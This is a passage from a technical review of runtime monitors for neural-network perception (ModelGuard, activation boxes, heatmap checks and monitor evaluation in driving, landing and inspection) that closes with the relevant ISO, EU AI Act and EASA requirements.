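Carpenter, Ivanov and colleagues (2021), in *ModelGuard*, built a monitor around a Lipschitz constant and tested it on recordings from a small physical racecar. The car drives down a hallway and measures its distance from the walls with a laser scanner. A neural network predicts what 21 of the laser rays should measure from any given position and heading. ModelGuard then checks whether any position and heading could explain the real measurements:

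1. Pick a position and heading at random and run the network.
2. If the predicted distances match the measured ones within a tolerance, accept the measurements as consistent with the model.
3. Otherwise, use the Lipschitz constant to rule out nearby positions and headings as well. The constant here is 64, so if the mismatch exceeds the tolerance by 0.3, no setting within 0.3/64 ≈ 0.005 can match either.
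4. Repeat, and report the share of all settings ruled out so far as the confidence that the measurements are inconsistent.

Ruling out every position and heading would take about ten minutes, which is far too long for a runtime monitor. With the numbers in step 3, it would take about 57 million non-overlapping boxes to fill the space, at a measured 10.6 microseconds per sample. Finding a match, when there is one, took less than half a second, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest treating measurements as suspicious if no match turns up quickly.

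They tried this on recordings of four drives, two of which ended in a crash. A rule that raises an alarm when more than two-thirds of the last second looks inconsistent would have warned of a crash 3 seconds ahead. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the rule never controlled the car.

A match also doesn't prove that the system is working properly. In a simulation of an underwater vehicle, 18 of the 36 recordings came from a vehicle with a damaged fin. ModelGuard classified 21 recordings as consistent with its model, so at least three of those came from the damaged vehicle.

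ModelGuard works without access to the weights if someone supplies a valid Lipschitz constant. It uses the same constant for every input, and a larger constant only slows the search. Its results therefore do not show that high sensitivity at a particular input is a sign of error.

### Monitors of activation ranges

A simpler design checks whether the network's internal values resemble those seen in training. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training data through a trained network and record the outputs of a layer near the end for correctly classified examples. For each class, they sort these outputs into clusters and draw the smallest box around each cluster, storing a minimum and a maximum for every neuron. When a new input arrives, the monitor accepts the prediction only if the layer's output lies inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

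In their two-neuron example, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. An output of (0.02, 0.30) passes, but (0.10, 0.30) fails because its first value is outside the box. Each check took less than a millisecond on a laptop, even with several layers. The check needs access to the hidden layers but no gradients.

The size of the boxes acts as the threshold. In one test on handwritten digits, with a network that had learned five of the ten classes, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms. Larger boxes also let more unfamiliar digits pass without a warning. An older variant, tested on traffic signs, records only whether each neuron is on or off and warns about combinations it has not recorded.

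These monitors detect unusual processing, which is different from sensitivity to small input changes. Internal values may be normal for a correct prediction close to the decision boundary, and also for a wrong prediction that small input changes would not alter. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that networks often misclassify some of their own training examples.

### Gradients in defect inspection

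*When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for missed defects that is the closest to a Jacobian score among the industrial cases from 2025 and 2026 covered here. The check compares heatmaps from two methods, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, that show which parts of an image matter to the network. Grad-CAM uses the derivatives of a class's logit with respect to the last convolutional layer and gives a different map for each class. FullGrad includes the gradient with respect to the image and gave nearly the same map for both classes, "defect" and "background". The check flags a part that the network passed if the FullGrad map overlaps much more with the Grad-CAM map for "defect" than with the one for "background". The score therefore depends on the location of the large gradients rather than their size.

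The network had passed 906 parts in a public set of inspection images, 19 of which were defective:

| Check | Missed defects found | Good parts flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 | 13% |
| Heatmap score | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 | 14% |
| Heatmap score, image first shifted towards "defect" | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 | 4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that confidence cannot identify these errors. But the share of alarms that are real is almost the same for the first two checks, and the heatmap score finds more defects but also flags five times as many parts. A stricter confidence threshold might have done equally well, but they report only one threshold. The third check would send more than half of the good parts to a human inspector, which may be acceptable for brake components but not for cheap parts.

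This test used stored benchmark images, not images from a production line. No monitor described in this section computes the size of the input Jacobian for each case during deployment.

### Errors caught and accidents avoided

Many papers judge a monitor by whether it recognizes out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used the known labels to simulate a perfect detector, which flags every OOD image and nothing else, and tested it on 27 data sets with two networks each. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed more when the OOD images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly.

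Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore count errors. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and it was wrong on 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. They combined three monitors. The first checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for, the second checks image properties such as brightness, and the third uses activation boxes. The table converts their results into shares of the wrong and correct predictions:

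| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct predictions rejected | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Activation boxes | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

If images were rejected at random, 20% of the alarms would be real, so the first two monitors were barely better than chance on these images. Three monitors with these detection rates would together catch 51% of the errors if their alarms were independent, so the combined 48% does not show that each specializes in its own kind of error, although Dario and colleagues see it as evidence that the monitors complement each other. They conclude that the system rejects too many good images for safety-critical use.

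The activation boxes failed on very noisy images. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time, and the boxes rejected 6% of the wrong predictions and 46% of the correct ones. One likely reason is that this monitor examines only the runways that the network reports, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds none. The image-property monitor rejected every one of these images, so running both monitors is worthwhile. A sensitivity score for detected objects would have the same limitation as the activation boxes.

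Counting errors still leaves out what happens next. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, largely the same team as the OOD study, simulated a car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian in its path. They added a monitor that stops the car if the image contrast is too low or if detected objects appear implausibly. They then ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

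| | Hazard removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Counting detection errors in each image | 76% of errors | 6.5% of images wrongly flagged |
| Counting accidents in each drive | half of the accidents | 80% less driving |

The difference is large because a single false alarm ends the drive. The test included few accidents, with only about eight of the 53 simulations having one without the monitor, but it shows that even a low false-alarm rate per image can make a system nearly unusable.

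A false alarm can even be dangerous. In the same paper, a drone that can't determine its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor double-checks each candidate. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by the unsafe places it rejected, but about a third when judged by where the drone ended up. If the monitor rejects a safe landing place and there is no other, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is.

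The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends such tests of the whole system and describes simulations that replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor. None of the tests above evaluates a sensitivity score this way.

Such a score could account for the consequences of an error. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for one of 20. The linearized distance has a separate value for each rival class, so an operator could require a larger distance for dangerous confusions than for harmless ones. This would avoid alarms about fragile predictions whose likely errors are unimportant.

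### What the rules require

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Its second part, published in 2023, covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a stated property, such as giving the same answer for every input in a given neighbourhood. Engineers can use these proofs to evaluate a network before release. A raw Jacobian norm does not provide such a proof, because it describes the network at a single point.

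The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. People must also be able to oversee and interrupt these systems, and providers must keep monitoring them after sale. The Act does not prescribe a particular score, and it does not rule out one based on sensitivity. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council gave final approval in June 2026 to changes that streamline some of the rules, so developers need to check the amended text.

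EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is preparing more specific rules for aviation. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) describes this as the first of two steps, with a second proposal planned for 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

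According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), EASA's existing guidance distinguishes three things to monitor: the input, the output and the "situation representation", which is the model's internal picture of the scene. A margin-based sensitivity score would fit best under output monitoring, where the paper lists uncertainty estimates among the established methods. To get approval, a developer would still have to show that the score catches errors that matter in the intended operating conditions, at a false-alarm rate that pilots can tolerate.
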